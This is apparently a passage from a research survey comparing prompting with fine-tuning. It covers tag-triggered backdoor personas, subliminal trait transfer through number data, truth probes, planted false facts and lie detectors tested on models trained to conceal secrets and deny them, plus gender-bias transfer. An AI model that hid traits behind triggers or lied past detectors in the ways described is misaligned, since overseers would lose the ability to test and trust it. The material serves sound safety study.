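The persona can also be confined to certain inputs. Berczi and colleagues filled a prompt with equal numbers of Hitler facts and ordinary assistant answers, such as "As an AI, I don't have a birthplace", and put start and end tags around only the Hitler facts. When the final question had the same tags, the model identified as Hitler nearly every time, and without them it stayed close to its usual self. The tags act as a backdoor, a hidden trigger for unwanted behaviour, so a safety test that never uses them would miss the persona. Tagging the assistant answers instead reversed the pattern. Fine-tuning on tagged facts also produced a persona that depended on the tags.

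The researchers then tried to undo fine-tuned personas by adding counter-evidence to the prompt. The counter-evidence was ordinary assistant answers, for instance that an AI has no physical form and so doesn't wear glasses. It recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two epochs of training on untagged facts, but only 14% after five. If training had lowered a model's score from 90 to 50, for example, the counter-evidence would bring it back to 77 after two epochs but only to 56 after five.

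With four or eight counter-evidence answers in the prompt, the models trained for one or two epochs identified as Hitler more often than with none. Berczi and colleagues think the question-and-answer layout initially triggered the trained behavior because it resembled the training data, and that the content of the answers outweighed the layout as more were added. A prompt-based repair therefore has to be tested at the prompt length and on the checkpoint that will be used.

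A model fine-tuned on tagged facts identified as Hitler 60% of the time. Counter-evidence with the same tags lowered this to zero. Untagged counter-evidence raised it to 72%, which Berczi and colleagues interpret as reinforcing the backdoor. But with a hundred answers per condition, the margin of error on the 12-point rise is about 13 points, so the rise could be chance, and it is safer to conclude that untagged counter-evidence did not help.

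### Why some facts work only in training

The three datasets mentioned earlier that changed fine-tuned models but not prompted ones were about German cities, Israeli dishes and birds. Berczi and colleagues suggest that prompting has this effect only when the examples point to a coherent persona that is well represented in the pre-training data. A birthplace or a taste in music fits many people, but a dozen such facts together fit only one person, and the pre-training data contains a lot about him. Once he is the most likely speaker, the model can also express his opinions, which the prompt never mentioned. A list of old bird names might come from a naturalist of the period, but it might also come from a modern assistant asked for old names. The second explanation implies nothing about how the model should answer other questions.

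This cannot be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning on the bird names does evoke a persona from the past, so the model must already have had some concept of such a speaker. The evidence in each name may be too weak for a short prompt, or a prompted model may continue the list as a task without changing character. Berczi and colleagues have no separate measure of how well the pre-training data represents each persona, so they can explain why certain datasets failed but could not have confidently predicted which ones would. They plan to test less recognisable people.

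Political outlooks would be another good test, since they are common in pre-training data. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on factually defensible economics answers that leaned left or right. This shifted the model's views in the same direction on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste. Data on workplace policy and practical finance had similar effects. If prompting works when the persona is familiar, the same answers should also shift a prompted model's views, but this study covered only fine-tuning.

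### Subliminal learning

In the experiments so far, a person who knew the subject could at least see what the data had in common. Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model, the teacher, to another, the student, through data with no visible connection to the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025. In Nief and colleagues' version, the procedure has four steps:

1. The experimenter gives a model a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation, telling it that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. This model is the teacher.
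2. The teacher continues thousands of short sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes every answer that contains anything besides numbers and separators, leaving 10,000 examples.
4. The experimenter fine-tunes a fresh copy of the same model on these examples, without the instruction about cats, and then asks this student for its favourite animal.

The student often names cats more than it did before training, but the size of the increase varies greatly. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, trained five open models on 7,500 sequences each and measured the probability that an answer began with the teacher's animal. Averaged over the course of training, that probability rose by 3.0 percentage points, compared with 0.03 for numbers from an unbiased teacher. The rise was 9.1 points in Qwen2.5-7B, but there was none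 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1. But Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, used 30,000 sequences and got Llama 3.1 8B to name the target animal almost every time.

Scientific American reports that students trained on number sequences from a misaligned teacher became more likely to give unethical and dangerous answers. The researchers had first removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The effect also occurs with code and mathematical reasoning, and in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) demonstrated it on seven more tasks. The effect generally requires the teacher and the student to start from the same weights.

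According to Hadley and Gultepe, Cloud and colleagues also tried in-context learning and found that a model could not identify the trait even with hundreds or thousands of the teacher's examples in its prompt. This is fairly good evidence that the finding does not transfer, because the amounts of data are closer than in most comparisons between prompts and training. It is weaker evidence that the prompt has no effect at all, since a model's preferences might shift slightly even if it cannot identify the trait.

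### What a gradient can carry

A simple linear model shows how training can pass on a trait that the text does not reveal. Suppose a model has two weights, θ = (θ₁, θ₂), and its answer to an input x is

θ · x = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂

The teacher's weights are θ + δ, where δ is the change that gave it the trait. The student starts at θ and trains on the teacher's answer to x. With the squared loss used earlier for linear regression, one gradient step changes the student's weights by

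η(δ · x)x

The dot product of this with δ is η(δ · x)², which cannot be negative, so a small step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever x is about.

In a small example, the teacher's weights differ from the student's by δ = (1, 1), and the student trains on the teacher's answer to a number task, x = (2, 1), with a learning rate η of 0.1. Their answers differ by 3, so one step changes the student's weights by (0.6, 0.3). On an unrelated question, z = (1, 2), their answers also differed by 3 before the step. The step moves the student's answer to z by 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.2 toward the teacher's, even though the student never trained on z, because the two tasks share weights.

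Egan and colleagues cite a general theorem by Cloud and colleagues that a single, sufficiently small gradient step on any teacher output moves a student with the same base weights towards the teacher. The theorem concerns distance between weights, so it does not guarantee that a particular trait will appear. In the example, with a different x, the answer to z could move the wrong way.

Very weak effects at each training step can add up. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) describes a small image classifier that learned to recognise handwritten digits by imitating only a teacher's auxiliary outputs, not its digit predictions. Its average accuracy was 55%, compared with 10% for guessing. At 78% of training steps, the gradient pointed at least slightly in a direction that improves digit recognition. The gradient's average similarity to that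 direction was under 0.01, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction.

In a prompt, the numbers affect only the model's activations. The numbers are plausible and contain no reference to cats. Training also compares each number with the student's prediction and uses the difference to change the same weights that produce the student's answers about animals. Hadley and Gultepe looked for this contrast directly, replacing the system prompt for some teachers with activation steering towards the chosen animal. In Gemma 2B, the gradients on the steered teachers' numbers pointed partly towards the steering vector, but the activations did not. The pattern was weaker in Llama. For teachers with a system prompt, neither gradients nor activations revealed the animal, so this evidence does not cover the usual form of the experiment.

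A hidden trait can also pass to a student model through scores, without any text from a teacher. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model with a hidden trait scored the student's answers, and the student trained only on those answers. The student acquired the trait in 17 of 48 experimental set-ups, and removing the difference in scores between judges stopped the transfer. Putting the same answers in a prompt would leave out the scores that carry the signal.

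Many training algorithms keep a running average of recent gradients, called momentum, which has no equivalent in prompting. Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, took the momentum from training on numbers generated by a teacher model that loved owls and copied it into a training run that hadn't used those numbers. This didn't immediately change the model's outputs, but further training on clean data produced growing differences in its weights. Depending on the later training, the copied momentum could raise the preference for owls, lower it or leave it almost unchanged. Removing the source data partway through training may therefore not remove its influence, whereas deleting examples from a prompt does.

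### A prompt turned into a permanent vector

The theorem doesn't directly explain the standard experiment, because a teacher with a system prompt has exactly the same weights as the student. Dherin and colleagues' result suggests that the prompt could stand in for a difference in weights, since it acts on each input like a temporary weight change. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) argues for a simpler explanation, in which the system prompt acts mostly like one fixed vector added to the teacher's activations, and fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers installs a similar vector in the student.

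A test of this in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B compared two vectors, the average shift in activations that the system prompt caused in the teacher and the average shift that training caused in the student. The two pointed in similar directions. Removing the teacher's vector from its activations while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all the transfer, even though the system prompt was still there. Undoing the student's change along its own vector removed more than half of the trait. Adding the student's vector to the original model's activations produced the trait without training.

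The theory also helps explain which traits transfer. Blank and colleagues steered the original Qwen model with the vectors for sixteen animals. Neither steering nor subliminal learning produced a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs. Across all sixteen animals, the two effects had a correlation of 0.75. The theory also fits the requirement for shared weights, because different models represent the same concept with different directions. Steering a model with its own vector helped it predict its own trait-influenced numbers, but did not reliably help it predict another model's.

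Hadley and Gultepe's results conflict with this account. In their experiments, students of steered teachers learned the steering vector, but students of prompted teachers did not, even though they acquired the trait at least as well. Training a single vector on the prompted teachers' numbers also failed. The first discrepancy may arise because Hadley and Gultepe defined the vector using requests to tell them about an animal, whereas Blank and colleagues used the actual instruction to love it. That doesn't explain why training a vector from scratch failed. The two teams mostly used different models, so a single vector may describe the effect well in Qwen but poorly in others. Blank and colleagues themselves say that the vector does not account for the whole effect.

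Hadley and Gultepe favour the explanation that accidental connections in the weights carry the signal. When they added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. If the signal depended on meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives, noise should have weakened it. A prompted model could perhaps use a meaningful association, but an accidental link between a few digits and an animal has no meaning for it to interpret.

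### LoRA rank and the system prompt

Subliminal learning is easier to obtain with LoRA but can also occur with full fine-tuning, so Nief and colleagues go too far in calling it a LoRA artefact. In their experiments, the effect was strongest at a middle rank (8 for cats and 64 for eagles) and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found no effect with full fine-tuning. But the best learning rate depends on the rank, and training more weights seems to require more data. Later experiments that tuned the learning rate for each rank and used up to a million sequences produced the trait at every rank tested and with full fine-tuning.

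Their finding about system prompts matters more for comparing in-context learning with fine-tuning. They used rank-32 LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, with one of three neutral system prompts, and tested each student with all three. One prompt introduced the model as Qwen, one introduced it as ChatGPT, and one was empty. The table gives the share of answers that named wolves.

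| System prompt in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested with empty prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The fairest comparison is between students tested under the same system prompt, because how often the model names wolves by default seems to depend on that prompt. When tested with the ChatGPT system prompt, a student named wolves 96% of the time if it had been trained with the same prompt and about 19% if it had been trained with a different one. With the empty prompt, matching the training and test prompts made little difference.

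Nief and colleagues traced this effect to particular tokens. When they switched on the LoRA matrices only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, most of the effect on cats and eagles remained. When they switched the matrices on everywhere except on that word, the effect disappeared. With an empty system prompt, the effect depended on the markers that separate turns in a chat, and it disappeared when they trained and tested without those markers.

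Fine-tuning here stores a trait that a few familiar words in the context then activate, much as the tags did for the Hitler persona. An evaluator who changed the system prompt after training could easily conclude that training on the numbers had no effect. A fair ICL test would need to control the system prompt in the same way.

### When a number in the prompt does change the answer

One result seems to contradict the failure of in-context learning. In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B in its system prompt that it loved the number 23. The probability that it named the cat as its favourite animal rose from 1% to 90%. They call this subliminal prompting, and it worked for 12 of 18 animals.

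The proposed explanation is token entanglement. A model has many more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its internal state, so some unrelated tokens have to share directions, and raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the other. On this account, a teacher model with a preference for owls writes "087" slightly more often, and training the student on "087" makes it more likely to write "owl".

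Blank and colleagues note that Schrodi and colleagues later found subliminal learning even after excluding the entangled tokens from the training data. Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to the few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. In *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, Velmurugan (2026) found only a weak link between animals and numbers in Llama 3.1, with average correlations of 0.11 in the 8B model and 0.08 in the 70B model. Two small Qwen3 models, which split numbers into single digits, showed no positive link. Velmurugan adds that such prompting experiments do not identify how the trait passes through training.

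Subliminal prompting also differs from showing a model the teacher's data. The prompt tells the model that it loves one carefully chosen number, while the teacher's data contains thousands of numbers and no statements about them. The result shows that an arbitrary number can affect a prompted model's preferences, but not that the model can detect when certain numbers appear slightly more often than expected in a long list.

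Testing training data in a prompt and finding no problem is therefore poor evidence that the data is safe. Egan and colleagues look for the trait in the weights instead. They fine-tune the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher, which cover different tasks but carry the same trait, and search for a change that all the weight updates share. Exaggerating that change made the model mention the hidden animal in answers to unrelated questions, so the researchers could identify the trait without knowing it in advance. The method requires several training runs, which a prompt test was supposed to avoid.

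## Whether the change reaches what the model represents as true

Berczi and colleagues suspected that a prompted persona is mostly role-play and that a fine-tuned one goes deeper, but they had no measurements to support this. The model's answers cannot show whether they were right. A model playing Charles Darwin will say that light travels through an invisible "aether", and it may use the same words whether the persona came from a prompt or from training. Researchers have therefore examined the activations to see whether the model represents the claim as true, and have tested how firmly it keeps to the claim when challenged.

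### Reading truth from activations

A truth probe is a simple classifier that reads from a model's activations whether it represents a statement as true. To train one, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, gave a model 800 true and 800 false statements of plain fact and recorded the activations at one layer. They read the last token of each statement. A token can draw only on the text before it, so, as *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) explains, the last position has information from the whole statement. If x is the list of activations there, the probe's score is

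s = w · x + b

Training sets the weights w and the offset b so that true statements score high and false ones low. The direction of w is the truth direction, and only changes along it affect the score.

Raw scores are hard to compare between models, so the researchers calibrated them. Let m_F be a model's average score on known false statements and m_T its average on known true ones. The calibrated score is

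c = (s − m_F) / (m_T − m_F)

which is 0 for a typical falsehood and 1 for a typical truth. As an invented example, suppose m_F is −4 and m_T is 6. If adapting the model moves a false claim from −4 to −1.2, its calibrated score rises from 0 to 0.28. This rise is called the lift.

Fine-tuning can also rotate the truth direction. If it rotates by an angle θ, the old probe picks up only about cos θ of the separation between true and false statements. In Llama 3.3 70B, the cosine between the old and new directions was 0.97 after fine-tuning on a persona but 0.58 after training that caused emergent misalignment (EM). Sturgeon and colleagues therefore trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model and used the original probe for prompted models, whose weights had not changed.

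A probe can still work after the model it was trained on is trained further. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models. The probes worked almost equally well on chat and reasoning models built from the same base, although the relevant direction had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. The EM model's cosine of 0.58 corresponds to a larger turn, about 55 degrees, so retraining the probe was a sensible precaution. Retraining did not create the EM result, since the lift on claims that deny historical atrocities was 0.48 with the original probe and 0.29 with the retrained one.

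### Fifteen historical personas

Sturgeon and colleagues studied ten historical figures, such as Darwin and Marie Curie, and five general types, such as an Athenian chronicler. For each, they wrote 120 false claims the person would have believed and, on the same topics, 120 false claims the person would have rejected. If a persona changes only the model's output, the probe should score the two sets alike.

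They induced the personas in four ways. One was a system prompt describing the character. For in-context learning (ICL), they used up to 32 biographical questions and answers, as Berczi and colleagues had. For persona SFT, they trained LoRA matrices on 300 answers written in character. For character training, they started with a short document on the persona's voice and worldview, trained the model to prefer answers that fit it, and then fine-tuned it on its own self-descriptions in character. For comparison, they also tested models that had developed EM after training on bad medical advice.

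With all four methods, the probe scored the persona's beliefs higher than the matched falsehoods. The gap, in the probe's raw units, was +0.86 for the system prompt, +0.46 for ICL, +0.93 for persona SFT and +0.56 for character training. ICL probably had a smaller gap because it often failed to induce the persona at all. Only 50% of its answers to identity questions were in character, compared with 100% for the system prompt and 98% for persona SFT.

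These gaps do not mean that the model came to represent the persona's errors as true. Adopting a persona mostly lowered the scores of both sets, but the scores of the persona's own beliefs fell less. After persona SFT, falsehoods the persona believed had a calibrated score of 0.43, compared with 0.86 for truths known in the period. Training accounted for only 0.05 of the 0.43. The rest was there before training, presumably because outdated science sounds more plausible than an arbitrary falsehood.

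Persona SFT thus resembled prompting, even though it changed the weights. This is less surprising because the fine-tuned models also had the persona's system prompt during the tests. The result shows that training added little to the prompt, but it does not show what training does without one.

The larger differences were between kinds of fine-tuning. The researchers read the probe and also ran two other tests. In one, they wrote a false claim into the conversation as the model's own answer and objected that many experts disagree. In the other, they asked a question whose answer depends on whether the claim is true. The figures are for Llama 3.3 70B.

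| Training | Calibrated lift | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona SFT | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The prompted models defended their claims even less often than those with persona SFT. All three models in the table have changed weights, so the kind of training mattered more than whether the weights changed. Behaviour also did not predict the inner change well. The persona SFT model had hardly any lift, even though it stayed in character almost all the time. The EM model had the largest lift, but gave misaligned answers to ordinary test questions only 6% of the time.

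The amount of training does not explain this. Sturgeon and colleagues trained another Llama model to be the mathematician Ada Lovelace, with the same settings and number of examples (7,049) as the EM models. It had a lift of 0.17 and defended 3% of its false claims. The EM model they compared it with had a lift of 0.44 and defended 46%. With 4,000 examples, Llama showed the same pattern, but both lifts were close to zero in the smaller Qwen 3 8B.

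The +0.28 lift in the EM result is an average over only two of the thirteen kinds of claim tested, denials of atrocities and praise for the people responsible, which had the highest lifts. The average over all thirteen is about 0.11, and for everyday facts such as capital cities it is 0.01. The 56% defence rate, however, covers all thirteen kinds, and the EM models readily defended plain factual errors too, so they can stand by a claim that they do not represent as true. They defended truths less often, at 35%, so this is not just a tendency to stand by any answer.

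It is also unknown whether EM reaches the truth direction when it comes from context, because nobody put the bad medical advice in a prompt and measured the lift. If prompted models are continuing a pattern of bad answers, as Afonin and colleagues propose, there should be little or no lift.

### Planting a single false fact

The two behavioural tests come from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), a study of how deeply a model holds a planted fact, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For the prompted version, they had Claude write twenty system prompts to make the fact as convincing as possible, and used the best one. For the trained version, they used synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which trains the model on generated articles, textbook pages and other texts that treat the fact as true.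 For each fact, they mixed 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

Prompting and fine-tuning both got the model to use a planted fact where it was only indirectly relevant, such as in code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. But when the researchers told the model to answer from first principles, or had a second model argue against the fact for four turns, the prompted model often gave it up. The fine-tuned model usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the second model. It was less reliable on planted facts that contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Longer reasoning barely changed the planted beliefs in a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B.

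Prompting appears to predict the effect of training if a developer only asks the model about the planted fact, but not if the developer also argues with it. However, the comparison does not control for the amount of data, since it uses a single prompt and 40,000 training documents. The volume and variety of those documents also help to explain why SDF avoids the weaknesses of fine-tuning on isolated sentences, such as a model's failure to infer "B is A" after learning "A is B". Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents were a main reason the planted facts generalised as well as they did.

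Earlier training also affects how firmly a model holds a prompted fact. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with each document's fact in a marked slot in the system prompt before it. They then put new facts in the slot. On simple questions, the original model acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt in 9% of its answers. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

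The measure counts an answer as a failure if it credits the prompt, so the original model scored only 9% partly because some of its answers named the prompt as their source. In a related test, the original model acted on the fact in 30% of answers but did so without citing the prompt in only 8%. The specially trained model was also easier to persuade to abandon a fact than a model trained on that fact by SDF. Even so, the experiment shows that prompted facts are shallow partly because of a tendency that training can change.

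### What the probes may measure

The probe results of Slocum and colleagues appear to contradict those of Sturgeon and colleagues. In Slocum and colleagues' study, ordinary truth probes classified most of the planted falsehoods as true and the real facts as false, in both prompted and trained models. Sturgeon and colleagues' persona prompts had no such effect. The two teams placed the statements in different parts of the chat, but Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they rescored their models with the other layout. The content of the prompts more likely explains the difference. Slocum and colleagues' prompts argued for the same claim that the probe then tested, whereas a persona prompt describes a person, and the model has to infer what that person believed.

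In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) also found that context can reverse a probe's reading. They replayed written conversations to Gemma 3 27B as though it had taken part in them. After a conversation in which the model claimed to be conscious, the probe's readings reversed for questions about its consciousness but stayed roughly the same for basic science. In a debate where the model argued each side in turn, the readings switched with the side it was arguing. Science fiction stories about similar subjects had a much weaker effect. The researchers attribute the changes to role-play, because a lasting change of belief would not reverse so easily.

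A probe may therefore detect what is true within the current context or role, which often matches what the model would say is true elsewhere. Slocum and colleagues' stricter test supports this. They planted twenty false and twenty true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and trained new probes to tell planted falsehoods from truths. These probes caught most of the falsehoods that ordinary probes had missed. Only the most plausible SDF facts, mainly about recent events, passed as genuine knowledge. But the new probes may also pick up quirks of the synthetic documents, such as more words expressing surprise.

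Sutradhar and Roger used a different method, which estimates which words a model's middle layers tend towards. When the original Qwen3-8B processed text based on a prompted falsehood, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared more than usual. This increase did not occur after the special training. This suggests that an ordinary model can use a prompted claim while still representing it as false.

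A probe meant to detect truth can also track other properties. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on data that separates truth from properties that usually accompany it. In one test, the instructions ask for an answer in square brackets, but the correct sum is in round brackets and a wrong sum is in square ones. A probe that tracks obedience will score the wrong sum higher. Another test uses in-context learning, with a prompt that contains wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, so that a false answer becomes more likely than a true one. The third gives the model a character who privately holds a false belief. Each probe failed at least one test.

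The likelihood test matters most for EM. Training on harmful advice may make hateful claims more likely, and a probe that partly tracks likelihood would then show a lift even if what the model represents as true hadn't changed. Persona SFT provides some evidence against this explanation, because it also makes a model assert false claims but caused almost no lift. Sturgeon and colleagues found that a classifier could tell the persona's beliefs from the matched falsehoods with 95% accuracy, along a direction almost unrelated to the truth direction. The model thus seems to represent what Darwin would say separately from what is true. Running the three tests on an EM model would show whether its lift survives them.

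### Lie detectors on prompted and trained liars

Truth probes are closely related to lie detectors, which are meant to detect when a model says something it believes to be false. Real examples of lying models are scarce, so researchers usually build detectors using models they have told to lie. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All (2026)* uses a typical method. The model makes the same statement about blue whales after being told to act as an honest person and after being told to act as a deceptive one, and the probe is trained to tell the two sets of activations apart.

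In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers often cannot be sure which of a model's answers are lies. When they told Google's Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think the prompt had changed what the model believed about itself, in which case its answer was false but honest. Fine-tuning poses a similar problem, because a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned only a reflex, without holding a contrary belief.

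Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to answer this objection by using models whose reasoning reveals the hidden belief. They wrote a system prompt describing a secret behaviour, collected a model's answers under it, edited them lightly, and fine-tuned the model on them without the prompt. One model believes that the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when translating her sentences into French, but denies knowing her gender if she asks. They made thirteen of these models from two versions of Qwen and trained the detectors from scratch on each.

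The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing scores 0.5. The first and last columns are medians. The middle column covers only the gender secret, induced by the original system prompt instead of by training.

| Detector | Varied prompted lies | Prompted gender secret | Trained liars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | near 0.5 | 0.52 |
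| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | near 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Probe read as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

The detectors were built on prompted lies and did worse on models trained to lie, but the switch from prompting to training explains only part of this. The first two also failed when a prompt produced the secret (middle column), so the kind of lie is at least part of their problem. Only the third worked on the prompted secret and then did worse on the trained models, which makes it the best evidence that fine-tuning itself can make lies harder to detect.

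On the trained liars, the first probe still tended to score lies above honest answers (AUC 0.75), but the threshold set on ordinary conversations no longer separated the two. A developer could not easily correct the threshold without already knowing which answers were lies.

A fourth detector, a language model that read the liar's written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained models. Cooney and colleagues caution that this detector had an advantage, because they had discarded answers whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. They also note that their trained liars probably still resemble prompted ones, because the training data came from prompted answers. Lies that a model learns another way may be harder to detect.

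## Social bias and data leakage, where the conclusion changed with the method

In research on social bias, most studies of fine-tuned models found that the stereotypes in a pre-trained model poorly predict its behaviour after adaptation, while a later study of prompted models found that they predict it very well. The studies also used different models and measures, which may explain more of this reversal than the difference between fine-tuning and prompting does. A comparison of how prompts and training leak private data has a similar weakness.

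### The bias transfer hypothesis

Models pick up stereotypes from their pre-training text, such as the idea that nurses are women. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) named the bias transfer hypothesis, which holds that these stereotypes reappear as harmful behaviour once developers adapt the model to a task. Developers should concentrate on removing bias from the pre-trained model if the hypothesis is right, and on the data they adapt it with if it is wrong.

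A test measures both intrinsic and extrinsic bias. Intrinsic bias is the bias in the model before adaptation, such as how much more probability it assigns to "she is a nurse" than to "he is a nurse". Extrinsic bias is unequal treatment in a task, such as sorting job applicants. Researchers then calculate the correlation between the two, which is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.

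*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared bias in word embeddings, an older technology that represents each word by one fixed list of numbers, with bias in the applications that use them. Its intrinsic metric, WEAT, measures whether words such as "physician" lie closer to male words than to female ones. WEAT correlated positively with application bias only in very restricted settings, and in many cases the correlation was negative or absent.

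Steed and colleagues studied RoBERTa, a masked language model, which learns by predicting hidden words from the text on both sides. They fine-tuned it to predict people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies, and separately to recognise toxic comments. For the biographies, they measured intrinsic bias as the model's preference for "she" or "he" in sentences such as "she is a surgeon". They measured extrinsic bias as how often the classifier correctly identified an occupation for women compared with men.

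Intrinsic and extrinsic bias were correlated, at 0.43 across 28 occupations and 0.59 across 50 identity terms in the toxicity task. But when Steed and colleagues deliberately changed the intrinsic bias, the extrinsic bias hardly changed. After they reduced RoBERTa's preference for certain pronouns, the classifier's rate of correctly identifying surgeons was still 1.3 times as high for men as for women. The biographies alone were enough to teach the bias, since even a model fine-tuned from random weights ended up with nearly the same pattern across occupations (correlation 0.93).

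A regression gave similar results. When the share of women's biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the classifier's relative success with women was 6.5% higher, while a large cut in intrinsic bias was associated with a change of only 0.5%. Steed and colleagues conclude that the original correlation arose mostly because the pre-training text and the biographies contain the same stereotypes.

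Pre-training still affected how well changes to the fine-tuning data reduced bias. Balancing the numbers of men and women in each occupation barely changed the pre-trained model's bias. In the toxicity task, deleting every comment that mentioned an identity term removed the bias only from models without pre-training. RoBERTa classified the single word "gay" as toxic, and could have learned that association during pre-training. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) also traced the mismatch between intrinsic and extrinsic measures in masked models to biases in the training examples and their labels.

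### A direct comparison in small models

Kaneko, Bollegala and Baldwin (2024), in *The Gaps between Pre-train and Downstream Settings in Bias Evaluation and Debiasing*, compared fine-tuning and ICL in the same eight models. They measured gender bias with three intrinsic tests and three task-based ones. They fine-tuned the models on the full dataset for each task, and for ICL they put sixteen examples from that dataset in the prompt. The table gives the correlations across the models.

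| Intrinsic test | Question answering, SFT | Question answering, ICL | Sentence inference, SFT | Sentence inference, ICL | Pronoun resolution, SFT | Pronoun resolution, ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| StereoSet | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Multilingual Bias Evaluation | 0.10 | 0.29 | −0.02 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.31 |

The correlation was higher with ICL in all nine comparisons. Kaneko and colleagues attribute this to ICL leaving the model's weights unchanged, and they warn against assuming that conclusions about bias in fine-tuned models also apply to prompted ones.

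The warning is sensible, but the evidence for a difference is thin. With eight models, a correlation must reach about 0.71 before chance is an unlikely explanation, and none of these correlations comes close. The nine comparisons also reuse the same eight models, so they are not independent. The models had between 61 and 256 million parameters, which is tiny even by 2024 standards. The fine-tuning sets held between about 13,000 and 170,000 items, so the regimes differed greatly in how much new data could offset the old stereotypes.

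### Near-perfect correlations under prompting

*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz et al., 2025), a study from Apple, reported much higher correlations in larger models. The study tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 (8B and 70B), Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B, all of which predict the next token. Its main task was WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", the model has to say who "he" is. Half of the sentences have one correct answer and the other half are ambiguous.

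Earlier work had used one measure before adaptation and another after it. Sivakumar and colleagues used the same one for both, which they call selection bias. For the occupation "nurse" it is

bias(nurse) = share of "he" sentences where the model picks the nurse − share of "she" sentences where it does

Suppose, as an invented example, that the model picks the nurse in 30% of the sentences with a male pronoun and 75% of those with a female one. The bias is 30 − 75 = −45 points, and the minus sign means the model associates nurses with women. A carpenter might score +50. The researchers average the absolute values over all forty occupations to get a model's overall bias, so that opposite biases don't cancel out.

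They measured this in two ways. For the intrinsic score, the model continued a text. For the prompted score, it answered a multiple-choice question about the same sentence, with or without solved examples. The correlation between the two sets of occupation scores was at least 0.94 in every model.

However, a correlation does not measure how much the bias changes in size. If prompting halved every score, taking the nurse's from −45 to −22.5 and the carpenter's from +50 to +25, the correlation would still be exactly 1. Something like this happened in Llama 3 70B. The table shows average bias in percentage points. The correlations come from an earlier version of the study, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024).

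| Model | Bias before prompting | Bias with three examples | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9 | 25.7 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0 | 11.2 | 0.94 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5 | 27.1 | 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.1 | 29.2 | 0.98 |

In Llama 3 8B, the whole improvement came from sentences with one correct answer, where bias fell from 27.7 to 5.6 points. On ambiguous sentences, it stayed at 46 points. The prompt helped the model use the grammar of the sentence, but the model relied on the stereotype as much as before when grammar could not determine the answer.

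### Changing the examples in the prompt

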